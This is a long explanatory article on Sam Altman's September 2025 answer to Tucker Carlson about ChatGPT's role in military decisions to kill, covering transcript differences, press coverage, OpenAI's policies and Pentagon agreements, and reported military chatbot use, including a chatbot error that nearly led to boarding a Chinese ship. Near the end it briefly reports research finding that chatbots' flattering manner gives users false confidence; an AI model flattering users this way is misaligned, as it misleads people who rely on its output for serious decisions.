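# Sam Altman's answer to Tucker Carlson on ChatGPT and military decisions to kill

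## What Carlson asked, what Altman said and how it was reported

On 10 September 2025 the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson published an interview with Sam Altman, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI. About halfway through, Carlson asked whether Altman would let governments use OpenAI's technology to kill people. Altman replied that the company was not going to build attack drones. Carlson then asked whether the technology would play a part in the decision to kill. Altman said he did not know how people in the military use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, but suspected that many of them ask it for advice. The exchange took less than two minutes. Altman's answer can be read as evasive or as an honest admission that he did not know, depending partly on wording that several news outlets cut or changed.

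Altman founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others. Musk resigned in 2018 and has since sued the company, according to Gizmodo's *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark*. Altman still led OpenAI a year after the interview, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). ChatGPT answers questions and drafts text in ordinary language, and about 700 million people used it every week at the time of the interview, according to Pirate Wires (2025). Carlson, a former Fox News host, now runs his own interview show. Gizmodo noted that he often describes the leaders of AI companies on the show as godless people trying to build a god.

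Carlson's questions touched on two different military uses of software. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action. One example is a munition that circles over an area and dives at any radar it detects. Decision support software informs a choice that a person then makes. It might summarise intelligence reports or compare ways of attacking a convoy, but an officer still chooses one and gives the order. A chatbot can provide decision support without being connected to a weapon, so a company can refuse to put its product in weapons and still have it inform a decision to kill. Altman later drew roughly this line. In a February 2026 memo to staff, he ruled out AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance but made clear that he still wanted a deal to bring ChatGPT into sensitive military settings, according to Axios' *Sam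 Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

### The exchange

The passage runs from 27:19 to 29:00 in a time-stamped transcript by Cockatoo, an automatic transcription service. This transcript omits speaker names and once renders ChatGPT as "Chachapiti", but it keeps the hesitations that editors remove. Two edited transcripts, by The Singju Post and in Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview*, name the speakers. Transcription can easily add or drop a negative, so it helps to compare all three. Elsewhere in the interview, both edited versions have Altman doubting that he can imagine ChatGPT telling a terminally ill person that suicide is among their options, while in the automatic one he says he can imagine it. In the military passage, all three have the same "no", "I don't know", "suspect" and "probably".

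Altman had been talking about what ChatGPT should tell a very sick adult at the end of life when Carlson changed the subject. Carlson said Altman already faced a moral quandary: "will you allow governments to use your technology to kill people?" Altman replied that OpenAI was not going to "build killer attack drones", which addressed what the company would make rather than what it would allow governments to do with its technology.

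The transcripts differ on who said "Will you" at this point. The Singju Post attributes the words to Altman, as a false start to his answer, while Scraps from the Loft attributes them to Carlson, as a repetition of his question. Cockatoo puts them on their own line, one second before Altman begins his answer with "Um, I mean". This suggests that Carlson said them. If so, he asked about permission twice in a row before Altman spoke.

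The two edited versions also differ on whether Altman's "No" is a complete sentence. One reads "No, I don't" and the other "No. I don't". The second makes better sense, since "I don't" is an odd way to finish an answer about what "we" are going to build. Altman was probably starting another sentence when Carlson interrupted.

Carlson moved on from drones and began to ask a narrower question, whether the technology would be "part of the decision making process" that results in killing. Altman interrupted before the last word to say that this was what he had been going to say. He said he did not know how people in the military use ChatGPT for advice on "decisions they make", but he suspected that many of them were turning to it. If he was cut off a moment earlier, he may have been starting to say this.

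Read strictly, the first half of the sentence has Altman assuming that people in the military consult ChatGPT about their decisions and saying only that he doesn't know how they do it, but in the second half he only suspects that such users exist. Spoken sentences often shift like this, so it would be unwise to rely much on the first half alone. Still, Altman brought up "decisions they make" himself, in reply to a question about decisions to kill.

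Carlson then inferred, as Altman had not, that some of that advice would pertain to killing people. He compared OpenAI to a rifle maker, who would wonder what buyers did with the rifles. Altman said "Yeah". In all three transcripts the word comes after the remark about rifles, so at most he was agreeing that a rifle maker would wonder. He neither disputed nor endorsed the inference about killing. For his third question, Carlson set aside the lawsuits that gun makers have faced and asked the moral question of whether Altman was comfortable with the idea of his technology "being used to kill people".

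Altman extended the comparison. He said that if he made rifles, he would spend a lot of time thinking about it, because much of the purpose of a rifle is to kill. If he made kitchen knives, he would still understand that they would kill some number of people every year. He began to say of ChatGPT that "it's not", but didn't finish the sentence. He seemed to mean that ChatGPT is closer to the knife, which has been disputed. He then spoke of the lives that people tell him ChatGPT has saved. He said he was "totally aware" that there were "probably people in our military" who went to ChatGPT for advice on doing their jobs, and that he did not know "exactly how to feel about that". He added that he liked the military and was grateful to it for keeping the country safe.

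Altman denied only that OpenAI would build attack drones. Taken literally, this does not cover autonomous weapons as a class. Many attack drones are flown by a pilot on the ground, and a company that builds no drones may still supply software to one that does. Altman may well have meant something broader, but he did not say so.

Altman said he did not know how soldiers use ChatGPT and, separately, that he did not know how he felt about it. He was guessing that soldiers use it at all, and he made this clear both times, first with "suspect" and then with "probably". He cited no usage data, no contract and no conversation with anyone in the military.

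In this passage, Altman left Carlson's first question open. He did not say whether OpenAI would permit a government to use its technology in killing people or in deciding to kill them, or whether he was comfortable with such use. Carlson had asked about governments as institutions, whereas Altman spoke of individuals in "our military" who ask a chatbot questions. A ministry that builds a model into its targeting staff's work is a different case, and so is a foreign army. Altman's silence on permission is more noticeable because he had told Carlson earlier in the interview that he was the person to hold accountable for ChatGPT's moral rules, and that he or the board could overrule his staff. That remark concerned how the model should behave, which is not quite the same as who may use it and for what, but in making it Altman claimed the authority to decide such things.

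### How outlets reported it

Most of the coverage was not about the military exchange. Roytburg (2025), in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*, concentrated on Altman's sleep, suicide and the small design choices that he says trouble him most, and did not mention the military. The line in that headline came directly after the military exchange, when Carlson told Altman that he seemed "totally unbothered" by heavy moral decisions and asked to see the angst. Altman replied that he had not slept well since ChatGPT launched. Asked what he worried about, he first said everything they had been discussing. When Carlson wanted specifics, Altman said that about 15,000 people a week take their own lives and that, if a tenth of them use ChatGPT, some 1,500 had perhaps talked to it first. He chose this example over the soldiers he had been speaking of half a minute earlier,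 and the press also focused on the topics he chose.

The other main subject was Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law and who died in November 2024. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, and the police found insufficient evidence of homicide. Carlson told Altman that it was murder. Musk said the same the day after the interview came out, which Fortune (2025) called a direct contradiction of the authorities' findings. Outlook Business' *Tucker Carlson Presses Sam Altman over OpenAI Whistleblower Death* led with the dispute. Gizmodo covered it at length, along with Musk and religion, but left out the military passage. Pirate Wires thought the interview had gone viral largely because of Balaji, although that part was a five-minute sidebar in a 56-minute conversation and the part on military use was even shorter.

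A few outlets did report it. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti ran a story on the day of publication, which the Namibian press agency NAMPA carried as *OpenAI CEO Claims 'Lot of People in Military' Turn to ChatGPT* (2025). "Claims" is too strong for what Altman said. The text below the headline was more careful. It said there were "possibly" a lot of such people and quoted Altman's "I do not know" and "I suspect", along with his words about decisions.

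CNBC's account followed on 15 September. It is harder to judge because one of its cuts makes Altman look more evasive than he was, while another makes his answer sound more innocent. CNBC recast the question as one about harming humans and reported that Altman had given no direct answer. That is fair on permission, but CNBC left out his direct answer about drones. It also shortened his next reply with an ellipsis, removing the words about advice on "decisions they make", which tied the advice to Carlson's actual question. Without those words, a reader could think soldiers were asking for help with routine tasks such as spreadsheets.

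ForkLog's *Sam Altman on Job Losses Due to AI* departs further from the interview. It says Carlson asked whether OpenAI would let the military use ChatGPT "to make decisions about killing people", which he did not. That wording combines his first question, on what governments may do, with his second, on whether the technology would be part of a decision. ForkLog printed Altman's remarks about rifles and knives as the reply, though they answered Carlson's third question. It left out Altman's "No" on drones, his "I don't know" and his "I suspect". It also dropped "probably", so that Altman appears to state as a fact that people in the armed forces use ChatGPT for advice on their jobs. The site also publishes in Russian, and translation may explain some of these changes. The passage ends by noting that OpenAI was one of four companies to which the Department of Defense had awarded contracts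 worth up to $200 million that July.

The Ukrainian site Mezha went further in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman spoke about the professions that AI can replace*, writing that Altman "reported" that the military was "already actively using" ChatGPT for advice. Nothing in the interview supports "already" or "actively", and "reported" is wrong because Altman said only that he suspected it. Mezha and ForkLog also both misquote Altman as saying that nurses offer "human contact and deep connection", where the transcripts have "deep human connection". One probably drew on the other, or both on a common text, so they should not count as independent sources for what he said.

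Some commentary also contained this assumption. In the introduction to its transcript, Scraps from the Loft complains of Altman's clinical distance when discussing "the technology's role in military killing", though he had described no such role. None of these outlets wrote that ChatGPT decides whom to kill, but a reader who combined ForkLog's version of the question with Mezha's version of the answer might well believe that Altman had admitted it. Altman had guessed that soldiers ask a chatbot for advice, and it was Carlson who said that some of the advice would concern killing.

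## Was the answer an evasion or an honest report of ignorance?

Few people have argued in print for either reading of Altman's answer. CNBC came closest to calling it an evasion. It reported that he didn't answer directly, and a few lines later noted that OpenAI was among the companies with a $200 million contract to provide generative AI to the US military, but it left readers to connect the two. The same article appears on Newsio as *Why is Sam Altman losing sleep?*. Scraps from the Loft accused Altman of claiming ultimate responsibility "while deflecting to collective wisdom", but it was criticizing how he explained ChatGPT's morals in general.

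A critic could go further than either outlet did. By September 2025 OpenAI had a partner in the defence industry and an agreement with the Pentagon, so Altman knew that the military was a customer. Yet he spoke only of individuals, as though the company's only connection with the military was through soldiers who had found ChatGPT on their own. The critic would say that Altman could not plead ignorance about ChatGPT's role in killing after calling himself accountable for the model's moral rules.

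The answer has a reasonable defence, though nobody seems to have made it in print. Altman could not have known what the soldiers among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users were asking, and he said so. He then volunteered that many of them probably ask for advice, which someone trying to avoid the subject would have kept to himself. He may also have been improvising. Gizmodo wrote that he seemed "blindsided" at times, though its example was suicide, a topic on which Altman told Carlson he was thinking on the spot and might change his mind.

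Elsewhere in the interview, though, Altman offered to fill a gap in his knowledge, which he did not do when asked about the military. When Carlson asked whether OpenAI ever gave users' information to anyone without a subpoena, Altman described his understanding and promised to double-check and follow up, according to The Singju Post.

Altman's remark about accountability helps the critic less than it first seems to, because it concerned the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. One such rule is that ChatGPT should not help anyone build biological weapons, even a curious biologist. Someone can answer for a rule without knowing every case in which it applies, as a hospital director answers for a prescribing policy without reading each prescription. But how ChatGPT should reply to an officer who asks which of two buildings to strike is also a question about its behaviour. Altman could fairly say that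 he did not know how often officers ask such things. His failure to say how ChatGPT should reply is harder to excuse, because that question was closer to what Carlson wanted to know.

### What OpenAI had agreed by September 2025

Until January 2024, OpenAI's published rules banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). On 10 January, the company rewrote the rules and removed the words "military and warfare". Users still had to agree not to harm themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example. In the changelog to OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company describes that day's revision only as making the policies clearer and adding guidance for particular services.

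OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but said OpenAI prohibited any use of its technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons or to injure others. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that the new wording put legality ahead of safety, since much of what armies do is lawful.

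Felix's statement would have largely answered Carlson's first question. OpenAI's written policies did not allow governments to use its technology to injure people, and the company repeated in October 2024 that they prohibited anyone from using it to harm people or develop weapons. Altman did not mention this rule to Carlson. He may have been poorly prepared, or he may have found the rule awkward to cite because the company had since agreed to work on what the Pentagon calls warfighting.

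In that October statement, OpenAI (2024) also said that its product policy and national security teams would assess each proposed national security use through a formal process. Six weeks later, on 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril Industries, a defence technology company. The two companies would work on systems that defend troops against drones and train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) also reported.

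Anduril's press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), is relevant to Carlson's second question, whether the technology would be part of a decision to kill. The companies planned to explore how AI models could condense urgent data and help forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats". Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, spoke of helping military operators make "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". This is decision support in combat, and Altman said in the same release that the partnership would help protect US military personnel. The main targets were unmanned aircraft, so a correct decision would usually destroy a machine. Still, nine months before the interview, Altman had publicly endorsed a project to help people in the military make decisions.

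The agreement with the Pentagon followed on 16 June 2025. The Department of Defense (2025), in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025*, valued it at $200 million and classed it as an "other transaction agreement", which lets agencies fund prototypes outside the ordinary procurement rules. The department wrote that OpenAI would develop prototypes for national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's office work. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) ran the agreement and expected the work to finish in July 2026. According to Newsio (2025), this was the first contract with OpenAI that the department had listed.

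The $200 million was the most that the department could spend, as both OpenAI and the CDAO said. On the day of the award the department committed $1,999,998, or about 1% of it. Newspapers that wrote of a $200 million contract were repeating the award notice, which gives that figure as the agreement's value. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that many other big Pentagon technology contracts spread their headline sums over several years, whereas this one was due to end in little more than a year.

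OpenAI and the Pentagon also described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote of "administrative operations" and gave as examples health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and cyber defence. It did not mention warfighting, unless cyber defence counts. In the same announcement, it said that every use had to comply with its policies and offered government customers custom models for national security on a limited basis. A month later the CDAO (2025) announced awards with the same ceiling to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its chief, Doug Matty, said that commercial AI would support essential tasks "in our warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and business systems. The office also said it was giving the combatant commands, which run US military operations, access to generative AI models. It did not say whose models these were, so they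 may not have included OpenAI's.

### What Altman had said about weapons before

Altman had faced a harder version of Carlson's question in May 2024, at an online event recorded in Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024). Michael O'Hanlon, a defence scholar at Brookings, asked him whether, if North Korea sent 100 aircraft towards Seoul, an AI-run swarm of defensive drones should have the power to shoot them down, killing 100 pilots. Altman said he had never heard anyone argue for letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or against using it to intercept incoming missiles. He saw a grey area between those cases, where much would depend on the time available, the system's degree of certainty and the number of lives at stake. He did not say where he would draw the line. He hoped it would never be "an OpenAI decision", and said that if it ever were, he would call defence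 experts, including O'Hanlon.

He said several times at that event that he lacked expertise, including on China and on whether AI would make war more likely. So his "I don't know" to Carlson was how he usually answered questions about war, not an excuse invented for the occasion. But answering this way had also let him avoid taking a position on lethal force for sixteen months, during which OpenAI had started working with Anduril on air defence, a field close to the subject on which he had said he had little to offer.

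Altman arguably had a position that he didn't state to Carlson. He seems to have believed that OpenAI should set rules for its models while governments decide when to use force. In March 2026 he told employees that the company doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology, according to a source cited in ABC News' *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026). Telling Carlson that would have been a direct answer, though unwelcome to anyone who wanted him to refuse.

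The closest precedent is Altman's talk by video link to a security conference at Vanderbilt University on 10 April 2025. The moderator was Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency who also sat on OpenAI's board, according to Vanderbilt University's announcement of the event (2025). Altman did not rule out helping the Pentagon develop a weapons platform. "I will never say never, because the world could get really weird," he said, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Won’t Rule Out Helping Pentagon on AI Weapons* (2025). He did not expect to do so in the foreseeable future, unless the alternatives were all very bad. Investing.com's *Altman on AGI* (2025) quoted him as adding that he didn't think "most of the world wants AI making weapons decisions". Vanderbilt University's own write-up, *Sam Altman on future AI* (2025), omits the weapons question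 and concentrates on his remarks about institutions, transparency and democratic values.

Five months later, he told Carlson "No". The two statements are compatible, because the Vanderbilt question was about weapons in general and the "No" covered only attack drones that OpenAI might build itself. September 2025 was also well within what counted as the foreseeable future in April. But he had given the security audience at Vanderbilt a condition and a time limit, and he mentioned neither to Carlson's much larger audience. Anyone who heard only the Carlson interview would have thought the refusal firmer than it was.

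Altman had also spoken about decisions at Vanderbilt, and he could have repeated to Carlson that most people do not want AI making them. In February 2026, according to Axios, he wrote to staff that OpenAI had "long believed" that humans should stay in the loop for high-stakes automated decisions. If so, OpenAI already believed this when Carlson asked, and Altman could have said it then. Either remark would have told Carlson more than a guess about soldiers' habits did, though neither would have settled whether ChatGPT should advise an officer who then decides.

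### What the agreements show that he knew

Altman could have known about a contract with the Pentagon without knowing what soldiers were typing. The June agreement shows that he knew of an official programme, and OpenAI's vetting process means that people in the company knew which uses the Pentagon had proposed. But a reviewer who approves a tool for analysing purchasing data does not learn what each analyst asks it. The programme was also less than three months old when the interview came out and was still producing prototypes, so there may have been little use to know about.

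When a lieutenant opens ChatGPT on a personal account, no contract covers the conversation and no review team has considered it. OpenAI could have learned something about such use by looking. At Brookings, Altman had said that the company finds misuse by combining many signals with a good investigations team, and it had by then acted against five state-affiliated groups. But catching foreign hackers is different from surveying how American soldiers use a chatbot, and there is no sign that anyone had done such a survey for Altman. He did have grounds for his suspicion. In January 2024 The Intercept looked through the custom chatbots available from OpenAI and found signs that US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork.

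Besides the official programme and the private account, there was a third route through Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models to government customers on its own cloud service. Poulson reported in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* that a Microsoft specialist had pitched these models to the US military in October 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use. One suggested use was generating images to train battle management systems, which help commanders direct forces. OpenAI said it had played no part in the presentation and had not discussed such uses with US defence agencies. When Poulson asked when military and intelligence agencies had started using Microsoft's version, OpenAI told him to ask Microsoft.

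Poulson argued in 2024, before the Carlson interview, that this arrangement gave OpenAI "plausible deniability". A company that sells its models through an intermediary and does not ask how an army uses them can truthfully say it does not know. Altman's answer might therefore have been honest even if his ignorance was convenient. However, OpenAI had agreed by June 2025 to work directly for the Pentagon, which would be an odd choice for a company trying to avoid knowing about military uses.

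On the evidence, Altman was accurate about soldiers' private use of ChatGPT but left out what he knew of his company's own military work. Carlson had asked about governments, and the most relevant fact was the company's three-month-old agreement with one of them. The answer was evasive in effect, because viewers who didn't already know about the agreement would not have learned of it from his reply. It is much less certain that he meant to be evasive. He was speaking off the cuff, and Carlson cut him off at least once and did not bring up the agreement or Anduril either.

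### Rifles and kitchen knives

Altman's best attempt at an argument was his comparison with kitchen knives, which has some force for the ordinary version of ChatGPT. Nearly everyone owns a kitchen knife, and hardly anyone buys one to hurt people. The maker can predict that some buyers will but can't tell which, and people don't usually blame the maker when it happens. ChatGPT is a general product too, and soldiers who use it to plan patrols are a tiny part of its business. Later in the interview, Altman said that people who find ChatGPT smarter than themselves still make their own decisions. If he is right, soldiers are mostly responsible for what they do with its advice.

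However, a knife maker has no control over a knife once it is sold. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, writes rules about what it should refuse, and can close accounts. Altman relied on this control when he said that ChatGPT should not help build biological weapons. The comparison therefore excuses him from predicting every misuse, but not from having a policy on the foreseeable ones. Military advice was foreseeable enough that he brought it up himself.

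The kitchen knife comparison fits much less well when OpenAI supplies a model to an army for the army's own work. A cutlery firm that agrees to develop prototype blades for soldiers, under a notice that mentions warfighting, knows who the customer is and roughly what the customer does. It cannot describe the resulting injuries as a statistical by-product of selling to the public. The rifle comparison is also imperfect, because much of what OpenAI said it would do for the Pentagon was clerical, and a model that sorts medical appointments is not a weapon.

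Critics of military AI would object even to the clerical work. The Intercept argued that nonviolent tasks, such as processing procurement orders, still help an institution whose main purpose is lethality. By that reasoning, the objection also applies to companies that supply the army's boots. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, made a narrower and stronger point to the same outlet. She said a company would be disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no part in developing or using weapons, because a weapon belongs to a larger system that includes command and control. Her remark predates the interview by twenty months, but it applies well to Altman's "No".

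The comparison depends on what a particular version is for and how much its supplier knows about the buyer. OpenAI has since moved further from the position of a knife maker. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, published in July 2026, the company accepted that governments were starting to use its kind of system for important national security work. Under the OpenAI policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, nobody may use its services for national security purposes without its review and approval, a check that shops do not make when they sell kitchen knives. Approved customers must also preserve human judgement over the use of force.

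## Do service members ask chatbots for advice that bears on killing?

Altman guessed that soldiers ask ChatGPT for advice, and he was almost certainly right. Carlson inferred that some of this advice would concern killing. That now looks right about chatbots in general, since US forces came close to an armed boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because of a chatbot's mistake. It is still unknown whether ChatGPT has given soldiers such advice.

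The strongest evidence about killing involves other companies' models, and tools that nobody has publicly identified, rather than ChatGPT on ordinary accounts or the version of it that the Pentagon now supplies.

### Around the time of the interview

When Altman spoke, public evidence suggested that soldiers using OpenAI's technology on their own used it for paperwork, as The Intercept had found in January 2024. In the clearest account of generative AI in an operational unit, marines did roughly what Altman later described, but with a tool other than ChatGPT. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2025 that officers of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit had used a system from Vannevar Labs, a defence technology company, to translate and summarise foreign news and other publicly available material during a Pacific deployment in 2024. They questioned it through a chatbot interface and used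 it to help write intelligence reports for their commanders.

Sorting news reports is very different from choosing a target. But commanders use intelligence reports to decide where a threat lies, so a bad summary can do harm even if no one asked the software about weapons.

In October 2025, a month after the interview, Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters at an army conference that he had been using a chatbot to help him make decisions, including ones that affected his troops' readiness. He called it "Chat", which probably meant ChatGPT, as several outlets assumed. He gave no example of asking it about the use of force, and readiness mostly means training, maintenance and staffing. His remarks therefore support Altman's guess about "decisions they make" more than what Carlson had said about killing.

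Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 Microsoft was offering GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, for top-secret networks, although the system still needed accreditation. An analyst using GPT-4 on such a network would not, strictly speaking, be using ChatGPT, but Carlson had asked about OpenAI's technology, and Altman narrowed the subject to ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT as an official tool

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, an internal platform that would give more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots. Google's Gemini went live first, and officials said that ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to the platform, but the military version, ChatGPT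 Mil, did not go live until 31 August.

Security testing explains at least part of the delay. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT after months of testing. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Claude was not added.

ChatGPT Mil is approved for "controlled unclassified information". *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) defines this as sensitive government information that is not classified but still needs specific safeguards. The Pentagon said the chatbot would support document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can chat with it, upload files and build custom versions for particular tasks. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms.

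On this description, ChatGPT Mil is mainly an office tool. The ban on classified material should also keep it out of most targeting, which depends heavily on secret intelligence. However, the approval covers what information people may enter, not what they may ask about. An officer could ask how the law of war treats a damaged ship without entering anything secret. The approved work also includes planning, which in the military can include planning attacks.

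GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. That is about half the people the platform was meant for. The figure is not a count of military ChatGPT users, because ChatGPT joined the platform two months later. Gemini was the only big commercial chatbot there at the time.

The figure also does not show what anyone asked, since a clerk who rewords emails and an officer who compares ways of attacking a convoy each count as one user. It does support the general part of Altman's guess. Service members and their civilian colleagues took up an approved chatbot in very large numbers, and the habit probably began before the Pentagon allowed it.

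### Questions about killing

At least one person has asked a military chatbot directly about a killing, in this case a US attack in which a second strike killed two survivors of the first. According to Futurism's *Strike One*, the chatbot answered that the order to kill them was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it. The user posted the answer on Reddit, and it could easily have been fake, but the news outlet SAN then found a military source with access to the same chatbot who got a similar answer. The chatbot was probably not ChatGPT on an ordinary account, since people apparently needed special access to use it.

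Both users were asking about something that had already happened, and neither had an order to carry out. But a soldier who did have an order could ask the same question and get the same answer, and the advice would then be an argument against killing. Neither Carlson nor Altman raised this possibility. Carlson's question assumed that any part the technology played in a decision to kill would count against OpenAI.

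*AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) summarises media reports that the US military used Claude in operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. Using a chatbot during an operation could mean anything from translating documents to comparing targets, so these reports are weaker evidence about decisions to kill than they first appear. They also concern a competitor of ChatGPT.

The Decoder reported that the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets in the war with Iran, and that one of them turned out to be a school. This is much closer to Carlson's question about decisions to kill, but software that proposes targets need not be a chatbot. The investigation into the strike on the school has centred on an analyst's note that others missed and on systems that did not connect with each other. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told the LA Times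 that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Adversaries of the United States use chatbots too. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who used Claude to gather targeting material on the US Navy, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Claude had helped build a program that could track naval positions from public information. The material also included ship and aircraft transponder identifiers and information about US personnel. Anthropic's account does not show that anyone fired on a ship as a result, but the targeting material was presumably meant to inform attacks.

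In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy for an "AI-first" force. According to Schuler, it included AI decision support for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Four months earlier, Carlson had to infer that some of the advice would concern killing. The strategy made it official policy to seek such advice from AI, though not necessarily from a chatbot.

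### The Chinese ship

The most detailed public account of a chatbot influencing a US operation is CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026). It describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military planned to intercept the ship.

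The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest and gave it to a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format for such reports and circulated it. Schuler observed that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

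CNN said how many sources supported each detail, as the long extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with a third source, said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials checked the report more closely and found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

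One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN was more cautious, writing that any US operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked turning into an armed conflict. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to its questions. US Central Command, which oversees forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, whose account appeared as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story rests on anonymous sources without official confirmation, but four people agree on the central fact, which is fairly strong support.

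Some retellings made the incident more dramatic. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, said the United States nearly attacked the ship, but CNN described preparations to intercept and board it, not to strike it. ynet credited all four sources with the details about boarding parties and aircraft, but those details came from only three of them. Still, if the crew had resisted an armed boarding, people might well have died over a cargo that a chatbot had misidentified.

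CNN did not say that the chatbot was ChatGPT. It could not establish whether the analyst had used a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) also reported in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The use of classified intelligence makes an ordinary ChatGPT account less likely, because such an account has no access to secret databases and pasting intercepts into it would have been a grave breach of security. ChatGPT Mil had not launched and is only for unclassified work. The analyst could have used an OpenAI model on a classified network, since the company agreed in 2026 to supply a model for one, but could also have used another company's model. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so even confirmation that the analyst used a government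 system might not show which company made the model.

As far as is known, the analyst asked what a ship was carrying, not whether to board it. Altman would probably have described this, correctly, as advice on doing one's job, but it nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship. A soldier can therefore get advice that bears on killing without asking about killing, so Carlson's inference is more plausible than it would seem from a search for explicit questions about whom to shoot.

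People made every decision in this case, including the decision to stop the operation. But the analyst accepted a false answer, and the commanders who acted on it seem not to have known that it came from a chatbot, so they had no particular reason to be more suspicious than usual. Research from early 2026 suggests that the analyst's lapse was ordinary. Researchers at Wharton found that people using large language models, the software behind chatbots, spent less and less time checking the results, and sometimes followed the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, according to Defense One (2026). A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattering manner gave users false confidence. Neither team studied intelligence analysts, whose training should make them more sceptical, though it did not help in this case.

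How often such things happen is unknown. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had occurred before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in selecting targets. Schuler likewise reported that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The ship became news because officials caught the error and someone disclosed it. Chatbots' correct identifications of cargo and the errors nobody notices don't make the news, so the number of published cases could mislead in either direction.

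Tian Feng, a Chinese AI specialist whom Feng quoted, recommended the traditional practice of checking intelligence against several sources. US officials checked this report only after the planes were in the air.

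## Can OpenAI know about such use, or limit it?

When Altman spoke to Carlson, OpenAI had no agreement to run its models on the classified networks where most targeting work takes place, but it has had one since 27 February 2026. On paper, the company can now see more of how the military uses its models and can refuse some uses. But the part of the contract OpenAI has published would not stop an officer from asking a model which targets to strike first, and principles the company issued in July 2026 can allow such requests.

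### The agreement and its red lines

The deal followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the first company whose model the Pentagon had cleared for classified systems. Anthropic wanted its contract to ban mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could make it lose other government work. On the morning of 27 February, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), Altman told CNBC that the Pentagon should not be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He also said that companies should work with the military if it respected legal protections and "the few red lines" that OpenAI shared with Anthropic. Later that day the Trump administration moved to blacklist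 Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI had its own deal.

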